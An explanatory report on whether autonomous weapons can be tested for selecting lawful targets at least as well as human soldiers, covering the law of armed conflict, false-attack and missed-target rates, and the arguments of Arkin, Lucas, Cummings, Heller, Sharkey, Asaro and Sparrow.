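# How to test whether an autonomous weapon chooses valid targets as well as a human

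## What a targeting decision involves and what a test would measure

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have relied on simple ones since the early 1980s, such as the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships that automatically finds and shoots at incoming missiles. Such weapons have so far fired mostly at clearly military targets in places with few civilians. Better sensors and machine learning now make it possible to use them against more kinds of targets in more kinds of places. Many people who defend these weapons, and many who want to regulate them, agree that an army should use one only if it identifies lawful targets at least as well as people do. Whether anyone could test for that depends first on what a targeting decision involves and which errors the test would count.

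The definition above is close to the one in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this definition the standard view and point out that militaries and their critics share it, although it is broad enough to include landmines. Some definitions are narrower. For example, a British doctrine paper of 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that can understand higher-level intent, which allowed Britain to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

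In September 2026 a group of government experts meeting in Geneva adopted a similar wording for lethal weapons by consensus, as its chair later reported to a United Nations preparatory committee. In a session recorded in a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the wording applies to a system based on what it can do, regardless of what it was designed for. It covers a weapon that searches a valley for any tank, but not one sent to strike a single formation that people have picked out. Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon either, because a person still decides whether to strike.

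### The steps of one decision

When a vehicle is on a road behind the front line, a person or sensor first has to detect it, which means only registering that an object is there. The next step is to classify it, for example as a mobile rocket launcher or a lorry. The attacker then has to determine its legal status, meaning whether the law of armed conflict allows anyone to attack it at that moment. If it does, the attacker still has to weigh the harm that a strike would probably do to civilians nearby. After that, the attacker chooses whether to attack, wait for more information or hold fire.

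Armies rarely leave a whole targeting decision to one person. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, describes how NATO filters possible targets for planned attacks. Staff gather intelligence on a possible target, check how reliable it is, consult legal advisers and send the approved targets to a commander. Days or weeks later, whoever is about to fire must confirm that they are aiming at the approved target. When a target appears without warning, one small team may go through the same steps quickly.

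An autonomous weapon takes over some of these steps, mostly late ones, and the number depends on the weapon. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that can circle over an area before it strikes, detects radar signals, compares each with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars and dives on a match. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and how close the match must be. Sari compares the Harpy with a hypothetical weapon modelled on another Israeli munition, the SPICE-250 guided bomb. The hypothetical weapon searches an area for several kinds of target, classifies the vehicles it finds, ranks them and divides its attack among them. A test of the Harpy would mainly cover radar recognition, while a test of the hypothetical weapon would also have to cover how it chooses between vehicles.

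Lawyers disagree about how much of the judgement can wait until after launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, takes a strict line. Under the position in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), commanders must assess the lawfulness of every possible strike before they activate the weapon, and they cannot hand that legal determination to a machine. Sari answers that the duty to verify a target concerns the particular object under attack. Knowing that rocket launchers as a class are lawful targets tells nobody whether the shape on the road is a launcher or a lorry, and with an autonomous weapon that identification happens after the last human action. Whichever of them is right about the law, this late identification is something a test can examine. (The ICRC also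 objects to talk of machines making "decisions", since a person always decides to launch. Here a machine's decision means only its output, to attack or not, and implies nothing about who bears responsibility.)

### The legal rules

Most of the relevant rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The basic rule, called distinction, requires attackers to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A crew that finds tanks and a column of refugees on the same road may aim only at the tanks.

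An object can become a military objective by its nature, location, purpose or use. Tanks, military radars and warships qualify by nature. A hill may qualify by location, a bridge by purpose when enemy troops are about to cross it, and a hotel by use while troops are living there. In every case the object must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Those circumstances can change, so an object's status can change fast. If an army borrows a civilian van to carry soldiers to the front, the van is a lawful target only while the army has it.

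Civilians lose their protection if they take a direct part in hostilities, and only for as long as they do so. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He loses his protection if he steals them to help the other side but not if he steals them for personal gain, though a camera might record the same theft in both cases.

The law also protects soldiers who clearly surrender, for example by putting down their rifles and raising their hands, and those who cannot defend themselves because they are wounded, sick or unconscious. Lawyers call such people *hors de combat*, or "out of the fight". A badly wounded soldier who keeps shooting is not protected.

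Even a military objective is not always lawful to attack. The rule of proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule allows some civilian deaths, including deaths the attacker foresees. For example, a strike on a tank in a farmyard may be lawful, while a strike on the same tank outside a full school would not be.

Finally, attackers must take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is what they think it is, and choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low. Sari notes that Britain's military manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has moved elsewhere, so a target list needs constant review. These duties apply to each attack, in addition to the weapons review, the legal check that parties to the Protocol must make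 before they use a new weapon.

### Four outcomes and two error rates

In this report, a valid target is a person or object that an attacker may lawfully strike at that moment. A tank outside a school full of children is a military objective, but it is not a valid target while the children are there. Each targeting decision, by a machine or a person, has one of four outcomes.

| | Attacks | Does not attack |
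|---|---|---|
| **Valid target** | Correct attack | Missed target |
| **Not a valid target** | False attack | Correct restraint |

Waiting counts as not attacking if the trial ends before anyone fires.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, which defends the lawfulness of many autonomous weapons, gives a realistic example of a false attack, in which an anti-tank weapon used near heavy construction vehicles may strike some of them. The Harpy provides an example of a missed target, because it breaks off its dive if the radar stops transmitting, even though a silent enemy radar is usually still a valid target.

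Two rates summarise the errors. The false-attack rate is the share of cases without a valid target in which the machine or person attacked anyway:

false-attack rate = false attacks ÷ (false attacks + correct restraints)

The missed-target rate is the share of valid targets that the machine or person failed to attack:

missed-target rate = missed targets ÷ (missed targets + correct attacks)

A single accuracy figure, the share of all decisions that were correct, mixes the two. Suppose a test consists of 100 valid targets and 100 civilian vehicles. Weapon A attacks all the valid targets and also 10 of the civilian vehicles. Weapon B attacks 90 of the valid targets and none of the civilian vehicles. Each has made 190 correct decisions out of 200, so each is 95% accurate. But A has a false-attack rate of 10% and a missed-target rate of zero, and B has the reverse. A human crew that also scored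 95% would appear to match both, though few people would regard A and B as equally fit for use near a town. (The accuracy figure also moves with the proportion of valid targets in the test, which matters when somebody has to set a pass mark.)

A test should measure missed targets as well as false attacks. A weapon that never fires makes no false attacks but is useless, and a rocket launcher that escapes may go on to kill people, including civilians. Requiring a closer match before the weapon strikes will generally reduce false attacks but increase missed targets. People face the same trade-off, and states instruct them differently. In Sari's survey of military manuals, Britain's gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial, Norway's allows an attack if the target is more likely than not a lawful one, and the French and Spanish manuals require reasonable certainty. Two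 equally sharp-eyed crews trained to different standards could therefore have different rates of false attacks and missed targets.

A false attack does not always mean that somebody broke the law. As *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* stresses, the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and an honest mistake after proper checks may be lawful. The error rates count what happened to the target, so they do not measure blame.

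### Recognition and legal judgement

Engineers can test detection and classification much as they already test image recognition software, by showing the machine pictures or radar recordings of known objects and counting the right answers. For objects that are military by nature, a correct classification also largely settles their legal status. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues on this ground that in a war between regular armies, telling lawful from unlawful targets is often a fairly simple exercise in recognising objects. The ICRC wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, because the risk of hitting something civilian is lower there.

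Other steps have no such shortcut. An image of a bridge doesn't show whether enemy troops intend to cross it, and the stolen weapons look the same whatever the thief plans to do with them. Judging proportionality means comparing expected civilian harm with expected military advantage, which are different kinds of things. The ICRC maintains that such assessments depend on context and values and are hard to reduce to a formula. If so, a test of these steps would have to score judgements on which competent lawyers might differ, and it would be much harder to build than a set of labelled photographs.

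Surrender falls between the two. The ICRC warns that to a sensor, a soldier laying down a weapon and raising his hands could look much like one about to shoulder a weapon and fire, and that states disagree on whether a white flag signals surrender or only a wish to talk. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that the law protects those who express surrender *clearly*, that nobody has to read a soldier's mind, and that machines can reliably recognise the usual gestures. Part of this dispute is factual, and trials with staged surrenders could show how often machines and soldiers each confuse the two movements, though not what an ambiguous gesture ought to count as.

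### A comparison with no agreed procedure

In 2005 Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command was already comparing military robots with people: "Will they do a better job than humans? Yes" (quoted in the reference entry *Warfare*, 2026). *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* uses a milder standard, that a weapon should recognise an enemy uniform about as well as a human fighter would in a similar situation.

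People often compare how well autonomous weapons and humans choose targets, but as of December 2026 there is no agreed procedure for making the comparison. International talks have not produced one. In November 2026, a conference of the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition. The states agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument. Its content and legal status remain unsettled, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

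UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has published scenarios that could be used to build a test. Its *Field manual multi domain scenario catalogue* (2026) describes realistic situations in the air, on land and at sea in which armies might use autonomous weapons, with questions about legal compliance for each. The catalogue is meant to help states think through how the law applies. Somebody would have to write down the correct decisions, and put people through the same trials as the machine, to turn these scenarios into a test of competence.

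## The case for testing machines against people

Soldiers mistake civilians for fighters, and some harm civilians on purpose. A machine that harmed civilians less often would save lives even if it still made mistakes. The only way to know whether a machine does better is to put it through the same trials as people.

### Arkin's claim

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made an influential version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He doesn't expect any robot to behave perfectly in war. He does expect that robots could eventually obey the law of armed conflict more reliably than soldiers, whose record he considers poor. (In one US Army survey that he cites, about a tenth of the troops in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians or their property.) He gives six reasons:

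1. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure what it has found.
2. Robots will carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, such as radar that can see through walls.
3. Designers can leave out fear, anger and other emotions that cloud judgement.
4. Robots can avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks this helped cause the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, in 1988.
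5. A robot can combine information from many sources faster than a person can before it fires.
6. A robot that works alongside soldiers could report their violations, which might deter some of them.

The sixth reason has nothing to do with how well a robot chooses targets. The others are predictions about performance, so a test could check them. But some of these advantages don't require an autonomous weapon. A drone pilot in Nevada is also in no physical danger, and an army could give its soldiers the better sensors. Software can also have a bias similar to human expectations, since a program trained mainly on pictures of enemy vehicles may be too likely to classify other things as enemy vehicles. How many of Arkin's reasons remain valid will depend on which people the machine is compared with and what equipment they have.

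In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin stated his standard more exactly, writing that robots should obey the law better than people do without carrying out the mission any worse. A robot would therefore have to make fewer false attacks than a person without missing more targets. He thought robots could achieve this, but "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations, which he thought more likely in wars between states than in counterinsurgency. His laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation. He supported a moratorium until such weapons met international standards, but added that if they ever outperformed soldiers, there might be a moral duty to use them.

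### The Arkin test

The military ethicist George Lucas named this standard the "Arkin test", a term he traces to his 2011 article. *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (Lucas, 2013) includes a modified version in a set of proposed rules. Under this version, an army may use a machine alongside people or in place of them once the machine has been shown to follow the law and the rules of engagement (a force's orders about when it may fire) at least as reliably and consistently as people do in similar circumstances.

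Lucas compares the Arkin test with the Turing test, in which a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. The comparison is loose, because a machine could pass the Arkin test while making quite different mistakes from a soldier's, provided it made no more of them. The Arkin test also concerns only obedience to the law, and Lucas writes that "we neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical."

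Opinio Juris' *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), a post on an international law blog, described a more demanding test, an "ethical Turing Test" in which the robot must be indistinguishable from a "morally ideal" human. Most real soldiers would presumably fail this test.

One of Lucas's other rules requires testers to quantify in advance how well people perform under the conditions in which the army expects to use the machine. Military contracts would then include those figures. Another rule forbids armies to let a machine decide to attack without human oversight, so a weapon that passed Lucas's version of the Arkin test would still need someone watching it.

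### Certification before launch

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed making the comparison with humans a basis for regulation. Many campaigners want a treaty to keep autonomous weapons under "meaningful human control". In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay in the magazine *Technology and Society*, Cummings objects that nobody agrees what the phrase means, and that people under stress, with seconds to decide, have little meaningful control. She would replace it with "meaningful human certification". People would first certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. The weapon would then have to be able to find and attack that target "with better than human odds", and to respect the rules of engagement if the situation changes.

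Cummings illustrates the problem with two disasters caused by people. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided weapon and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and reviewers missed the error.

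In April 1994, American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on an American radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the colleague on the same plane who was talking to the fighter pilots didn't know. One investigation counted 130 human errors.

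The embassy bombing was a failure of the first layer. The weapon hit the building it was sent to, as would a weapon that had passed any test of target-finding. In the Black Hawk shootdown, pilots misidentified a moving target, the kind of error that a comparison of pilots and machines could measure. But somebody on the radar plane had the information that would have saved the helicopters, and a test that showed pilots and machines only pictures of helicopters would leave out that part of the failure.

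Cummings sets different requirements for these two kinds of target. For fixed and well-mapped ones, she says the Tomahawk cruise missile already does better than a pilot. But people choose the building that a Tomahawk will hit, so her one clear example of a weapon that meets the standard is not an autonomous weapon as defined here. For moving or unexpected targets, she wants proof that the weapon is "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances". In 2019 she thought no system that relied on machine learning came close. She showed that image-recognition software could misidentify common vehicles in unusual positions, such as a bus on its side, which is rare on the road but not on a battlefield.

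She also admitted that engineers "do not know how to test these systems for possible errors", whether of commission or omission. A tester can count errors in a set of trials without understanding the software, but it is hard to know whether the count would hold in conditions that the trials left out, because nobody can predict which images will fool the machine. Cummings therefore puts the burden of proof on manufacturers and the armed services that buy from them. She would also end the American policy that protects arms makers from liability for accidents on the battlefield.

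### What has changed since 2019

Recognition software has improved a great deal since 2019, when Cummings wrote that no army was using offensive autonomous weapons in changing battlefield conditions. By 2023, Russia had the Lancet drone and Ukraine had the Punisher. Both can attack without human intervention, although it was unclear whether either side had used them that way.

The kind of AI that worries Cummings most has also changed. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she argues that governments should bar generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, from controlling or guiding any weapon until researchers can model and predict its "hallucinations", or confident false outputs. This position is stricter than her earlier one, when she opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, but it rests on the similar reasoning that a system should not be trusted with a weapon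 if nobody can predict its failures. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) also calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, but it recommends rigorous testing over outright bans for AI-enabled weapons in general.

Testing also needs people who can do it. AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, quotes Cummings warning that troops will die unless the Defense Department regains some of its capability. Jane Pinelis, an AI engineer at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory who spoke on the same panel, wanted the government to require tests that start early in development and that others can repeat.

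U.S. legislators are now considering how autonomous weapons should be certified. In June 2026 Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would set requirements for how the Defense Department reviews and verifies these weapons. A Senate panel also put rules on them into its draft of the annual defence policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it was uncertain whether the rules would pass the full Congress.

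### Breaking a decision into tasks

Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, who study military technology and international law, noticed that both sides in the legal debate ask whether machines can obey the law better than soldiers, yet hardly anyone compares the two. In *Beyond the Ban* (2022) they propose a research programme with six steps, to be repeated for each legal rule:

1. List the mental tasks that anyone, human or machine, must perform to follow the rule.
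2. Find out how well machines perform those tasks now.
3. Project how machines might improve.
4. Find out how well soldiers perform the same tasks now.
5. Find out whether soldiers can improve.
6. Map the situations in which machines should follow the rule better than soldiers, and those in which soldiers should do better.

A test can supply the second and fourth steps, while the third and fifth also involve forecasts. The result is a separate comparison for each situation, so a machine could do better than people in some situations and worse in others.

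Trabucco and Heller apply the first step to two scenes. In one, an attacker sees a parked civilian truck, loaded with building supplies, in an area where enemy forces are operating. In the other, a group of women cut grass with metal sickles in a place where enemy forces have attacked before. Neither the truck nor the women are valid targets. The tasks below come from Trabucco and Heller, and the trials beside them are examples of how a tester might score each task.

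| Scene | Task | Possible trial |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | Recognise a vehicle | Mix vehicles with gun emplacements |
| Truck | Recognise a truck | Mix trucks with tanks |
| Truck | Recognise that it is civilian | Mix civilian trucks with army trucks |
| Truck | Recognise building supplies for civilian use | Mix such loads with ammunition |
| Women | Recognise ordinary civilian clothes | Mix civilians with uniformed soldiers |
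| Women | Avoid seeing an armed group's emblem where there is none | Mix plain clothes with clothes that carry emblems |
| Women | Recognise that they are cutting grass | Mix grass-cutting with trench-digging |
| Women | Recognise sickles | Mix sickles with rifles |

The lists turn a vague question about obeying the law into things a tester can count. But the right decision in both scenes is to hold fire, so a machine that never fired would get full marks. The test also needs a counterpart to each scene with a valid target, such as a similar truck full of ammunition. The last truck task is hard because a camera may show bags of cement but not whether they are meant for a school or a bunker.

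The second scene really happened in Afghanistan. American soldiers inferred hostile intent from earlier attacks in the area. They assumed the women were men because they saw no headscarves; the women were using them to carry the grass. The soldiers also mistook the sickles for guns. They killed one of the group and injured four, and all five were between six and seventeen years old.

Only the mistake about the sickles corresponds directly to a task on the list. Men cutting grass would have been civilians too, so the list doesn't include telling men from women. The soldiers' expectation of an attack may well have made their other mistakes more likely. If a machine performed each of four tasks correctly 98% of the time, and its errors were unrelated, it would get all four right about 92% of the time. That calculation doesn't hold if one false belief can cause several errors. A test would therefore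 have to score whole decisions as well as separate tasks, and some trials should include misleading background, such as a report of a recent ambush.

Trabucco and Heller expect machines to do better than people eventually, at least in some situations, but they do not claim to know whether a person or a machine would do better in either scene. They call their own analysis "impressionistic", and it covers only distinction.

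### The idealised soldier

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller argues that critics who say machines will never obey the law as well as soldiers have an idealised soldier in mind, one who sees accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and acts as he intends. According to Heller, psychological research shows that no such person exists, least of all in combat.

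Heller's best example comes from Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. Human Rights Watch argues that a soldier would understand the mother's fear and the children's game, while a machine might see only two armed people and a third running towards it. Heller replies that if the guns are visibly toys, the task is to recognise objects, which machines do well. If the mother shouts something like "stop playing", a machine could understand the words, perhaps better than a foreign soldier. But if the guns look real and her words are unclear, he concedes that a person would understand the situation better.

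Heller then supposes that the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a friend killed. There is fighting all around him, and the boys are fifteen. To hold his fire, he must read the mother's expression as fear, see that the boys are playing, conclude that they are no threat and lower his weapon in time. People can do all of these things, but Heller thinks this soldier would probably fail at one of them.

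I would not take this as evidence that a machine would do better.

Heller gives a good reason to measure soldiers as they are, tired and frightened, but he has no measurements of a machine in the same scene. Some of his evidence about recognition comes from software that sorts photographs of consumer goods, which is a very different task from recognizing targets in combat. Comparing today's exhausted recruit with a machine that engineers may build one day would repeat the critics' mistake in reverse. Heller accepts that machines may never reach the standard. Schieman, replying to Arkin in the journal *Existenz*, argues that following the law is technically more demanding for a machine than optimists suggest, and that whether engineers can manage it is an empirical question.

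Critics also differ over which soldier a machine should be compared with. Heller says that most critics who argue from consequences accept "at least as well as human soldiers" as the standard. But one of the statements he cites, by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, refers to a "competent and conscientious" soldier. That soldier falls between Heller's exhausted recruit and a moral ideal, so a machine might do better than the recruit but worse than the conscientious soldier.

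Heller's argument also applies to people who supervise weapons. They tend to trust a reliable machine too much, and warnings do little to help. He therefore prefers Cummings's certification, in which people make the important decisions before the fighting, with time to think. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks the US Congress for both a certification system and a minimum of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with some exceptions. On Heller's view, the five seconds would add little. Time to think makes errors less likely, but certifiers need checking too, since the people who chose the target in Belgrade picked the wrong building even though they were not under fire.

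### From "better on average" to "should be used"

Suppose a test did show that a machine made fewer errors than soldiers. Arkin, Lucas, Cummings and Heller all think that an army could then have a duty to use it. Trabucco and Heller find this duty in the existing rule on precautions, which covers the choice of weapon. If a machine would harm fewer civilians than soldiers would, they argue, a state that has the machine must use it. (Some critics would object even to a machine that never made a mistake, because they believe that no machine should kill people.)

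A machine can make fewer false attacks than soldiers on average and still make more in some places. For example, a test might include 1,000 trials without a valid target, 900 on open roads and 100 in villages. If soldiers make false attacks in 5% of the trials in both places, they make 50 in all. If the machine makes them in 1% of the road trials and 20% of the village trials, it makes 29 in all. But its rate in villages is four times the soldiers' rate, so an army that used it there would kill more civilians. Trabucco and Heller's sixth step guards against this, because the army would use the machine on the roads and soldiers in the villages.

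Machines with a lower error rate than soldiers can also make more errors in total if they are used more. If soldiers encounter 1,000 civilian vehicles and attack 4% of them, they make 40 false attacks. Machines that attack only 2% would make 60 if they encountered 3,000. Armies plan to use many more of these weapons. In Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026), General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, calls them a "key and essential part" of what is coming. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes a speaker who put the budget request for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group at $55 billion for fiscal year 2027, up from $225 million the year before.

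Heller concedes that if machines reduce casualties among soldiers and civilians, democracies may go to war more readily. He considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, although he notes that it applies to any weapon that makes war less deadly for those who use it or for civilians. A test of competence measures errors per decision, so it cannot predict how many targeting decisions there will be.

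The duty to take precautions also depends on the alternatives. An army can often send soldiers with better software, or wait. If soldiers helped by a machine made fewer errors than either did alone, the duty would favour using both together.

### As good as, or clearly better

Supporters of the comparison disagree about how well a machine must do. Lucas considers its use permissible if it does as well as people, and a duty only if it both obeys the law better and reduces the risk to one's own side. Heller also sets the standard at "at least as well". Cummings asks that machines perform significantly better than people when targets move or appear unexpectedly.

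The argument for accepting a machine that only matches human accuracy in choosing targets is that it can take a soldier's place in danger. Lucas holds that armies owe their own people every possible reduction in risk. If a machine and a crew would make the same errors, sending the crew exposes them to enemy fire without protecting any more civilians.

The case for a margin is that a machine's lead in a test may not hold in battle. Suppose a machine makes false attacks in 4% of trials and human crews in 5%. If smoke and decoys doubled the machine's rate in battle but raised the crews' by half, the machine would be worse, at 8% against 7.5%. Cummings's example of the overturned bus is a reason to fear such a drop, especially where conditions vary most. A wider margin therefore makes more sense for a weapon that hunts vehicles near villages than for one that attacks warships on the open sea.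 Cummings does not say how large a margin "significantly" requires.

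## The case that no such test can settle the matter

Some critics would reject an autonomous weapon no matter how far it outperformed people in a test, and they give two separate reasons. The first is that nobody can establish in advance whether a machine will choose valid targets, because validity depends on what people intend and do at the moment of the strike. Critics who give this reason doubt that a test could produce a result worth trusting. The second is that machines should not decide to kill people even if they always choose correctly, so a critic could trust the test result completely and still want a ban.

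### Context, intent and conduct

In August 2009, Ray Ramos and his platoon of US Army Rangers, an elite infantry force, had been fighting for twenty hours in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and getting closer. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

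Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that it would still be a mistake to let a machine make such decisions. He accepts that software might have helped him by combining the reports and pointing out contradictions. He also thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over the open ocean, where there is little they could mistake for a target. But in close combat on the ground, he says, more data and computing power will not give a machine judgement. A child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer which from behaviour, social cues and context, while a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

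Fourteen years earlier, in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, listed three things that robots lack and would need in order to tell fighters from civilians:

1. Good enough sensors and vision software. A robot's sensors may detect a human, he wrote, but they reveal little else.
2. A definition of "civilian" that a programmer can turn into code. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant.
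3. Common sense and awareness of the battlefield, which a robot would still lack if it had perfect sensors.

Sharkey points out that the Harpy can recognise an enemy radar but not whether the radar stands on an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school. He divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming the weapon to do the least harm, and software can help with it. If there are 200 children in a school near the target, the software might find a bomb that kills 50 of them instead of all 200. The hard problem is whether to attack at all, which he considers a subjective decision that only a responsible human commander should make.

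Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) adds that telling a fighter from a civilian often means judging intention from tone of voice, facial expression or body language. People can do this because they can identify with other people. The law judges proportionality by what a reasonable commander would have done, and Human Rights Watch doubts that a programmer could make a machine act reasonably in unforeseen situations.

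The ICRC is particularly concerned about the time between launch and strike. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack only targets whose legal status is unlikely to change in that time. A soldier who is shot can become protected within seconds. He may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently because of the pain, or move towards enemy lines to surrender and get treatment. An autonomous weapon looks for a general profile, such as a shape or a heat signature, and the ICRC believes that no profile can cover all the ways people behave in war. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, and it wants a treaty to ban those attacks.

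If these critics are right, even a perfect score would prove little. No test can include every scene that war might produce, and the enemy will try to create scenes that the testers never thought of. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and other countermeasures among the reasons these weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime.

### Whether anyone can test judgement

Ramos's story fits poorly with his own argument, because he had human judgement, experienced soldiers and good communications and, as he admits, still got it wrong. Heller would expect such a mistake from anyone after twenty hours of fighting.

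The story also shows that a decision can require judgement and still have a right answer. Either there were enemy fighters where Ramos's men were aiming or there were not. A tester could stage similar scenes, with the same radio messages and half-seen movement, put enemy fighters on the ridge in some trials and friendly troops in others, and have platoon leaders and machines decide whether to fire. If the tester staged the scene with the child by the road, they would also know whether the child was playing or planting a bomb. But staging a scene does not settle Sharkey's hard problem of how many civilian deaths a target is worth, and experts may disagree about the answer.

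Armies also train soldiers in a limited number of exercises and then trust them in situations that no exercise covered. But a good score is stronger evidence about a person than about a machine. A soldier who has learned to accept surrender from people with raised hands will probably understand a man on a stretcher who holds up his empty palms. A machine with the same score may have learned only to recognise the actors who played the surrendering soldiers. Sharkey warns that a machine can go wrong "in a way that no human ever would". Testers can make a machine's score stronger evidence by adding scenes unlike any in its training data, but they cannot make it as strong as the same score from a person.

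Some protected conduct has clear outward signs, and armies could make the signs clearer. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow considers a "surrender beacon", a device that soldiers would carry to signal that they had stopped fighting. A machine could detect it easily, but the beacon would not protect a badly wounded soldier who had no chance to use it, and who might look to a robot much like a soldier lying in ambush. Sparrow adds that a warship with a hole below the waterline, whose whole crew is busy keeping it afloat, may look the same on radar as one ready to fight.

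If the sensor data are the same in both cases, a person who has only those data will also fail to tell the two apart. People often do better because they know something else, for example that a torpedo hit the ship an hour ago. A fair test would show how much that knowledge helps, and whether a machine given the same report could use it.

Some of Sharkey's reasons have held up better than others. In 2012 he thought robots might become capable of limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. Vision software has improved much faster than that. *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that rapid progress is a major problem for any ban based on the technology available at the time. Sharkey's point about definitions also applies less directly now, because machine-learning systems learn from labelled examples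 and don't need a written definition of a civilian, although whoever labels the examples still has to decide who is a civilian. His third reason, that robots lack common sense, remains the most serious, though he offered it as a suspicion rather than a proof.

The ICRC reads the law as requiring people to determine whether each attack is lawful, and they keep that duty however well a machine performs. But the ICRC also says that reliability in selecting targets is critical to whether a weapon is indiscriminate, and the law bans indiscriminate weapons. On its view, then, test results could be enough to reject a weapon but not to approve one.

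### Objections to killing by machine

In 2009 Sharkey and Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro. Its mission statement included the sentence "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, separates two questions this sentence might raise, the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well and the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all.

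Asaro argues that an autonomous weapon should not decide whom to kill, however well it scores on a test. Everyone has a right to life, which a state may override only under certain conditions, and somebody has to decide whether those conditions apply to a particular person. He likens this to the work of a court, where people weigh conflicting interpretations and can be asked to justify the result. Even if a program someday reached verdicts with fewer errors than judges do, Asaro would reject it, because he thinks justice consists partly in having other people consider one's case.

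The obvious difficulty is that soldiers seldom give their enemies anything like a hearing. A machine-gunner may have one second to decide. Asaro accepts that we should make allowances for people under such pressure, but he doesn't want their performance to become the standard. He also thinks that a poorly trained person who has to approve a list of targets on a screen, with no time to think, may be no better than an automaton.

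Sparrow's objection concerns respect. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person, which requires some relationship between the killer and the person killed. Sparrow suggests that this relationship seems to be missing if a machine chooses the target, however reliable the machine is. He then raises a problem for his own argument, which is that an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates rarely knows whom it will kill either. If a robot is just another tool, the relationship exists between the officer who launches it and the people it kills.

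Sparrow therefore rests his objection on what the choice of weapon expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no pain, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on convention, and Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that are allowed to kill. He concedes that relying on convention makes the case weaker than critics would like, but he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty. This reliance also makes his objection less permanent than Asaro's. It would weaken if people came to see these weapons as a normal way to fight, and good test results might contribute to that change.

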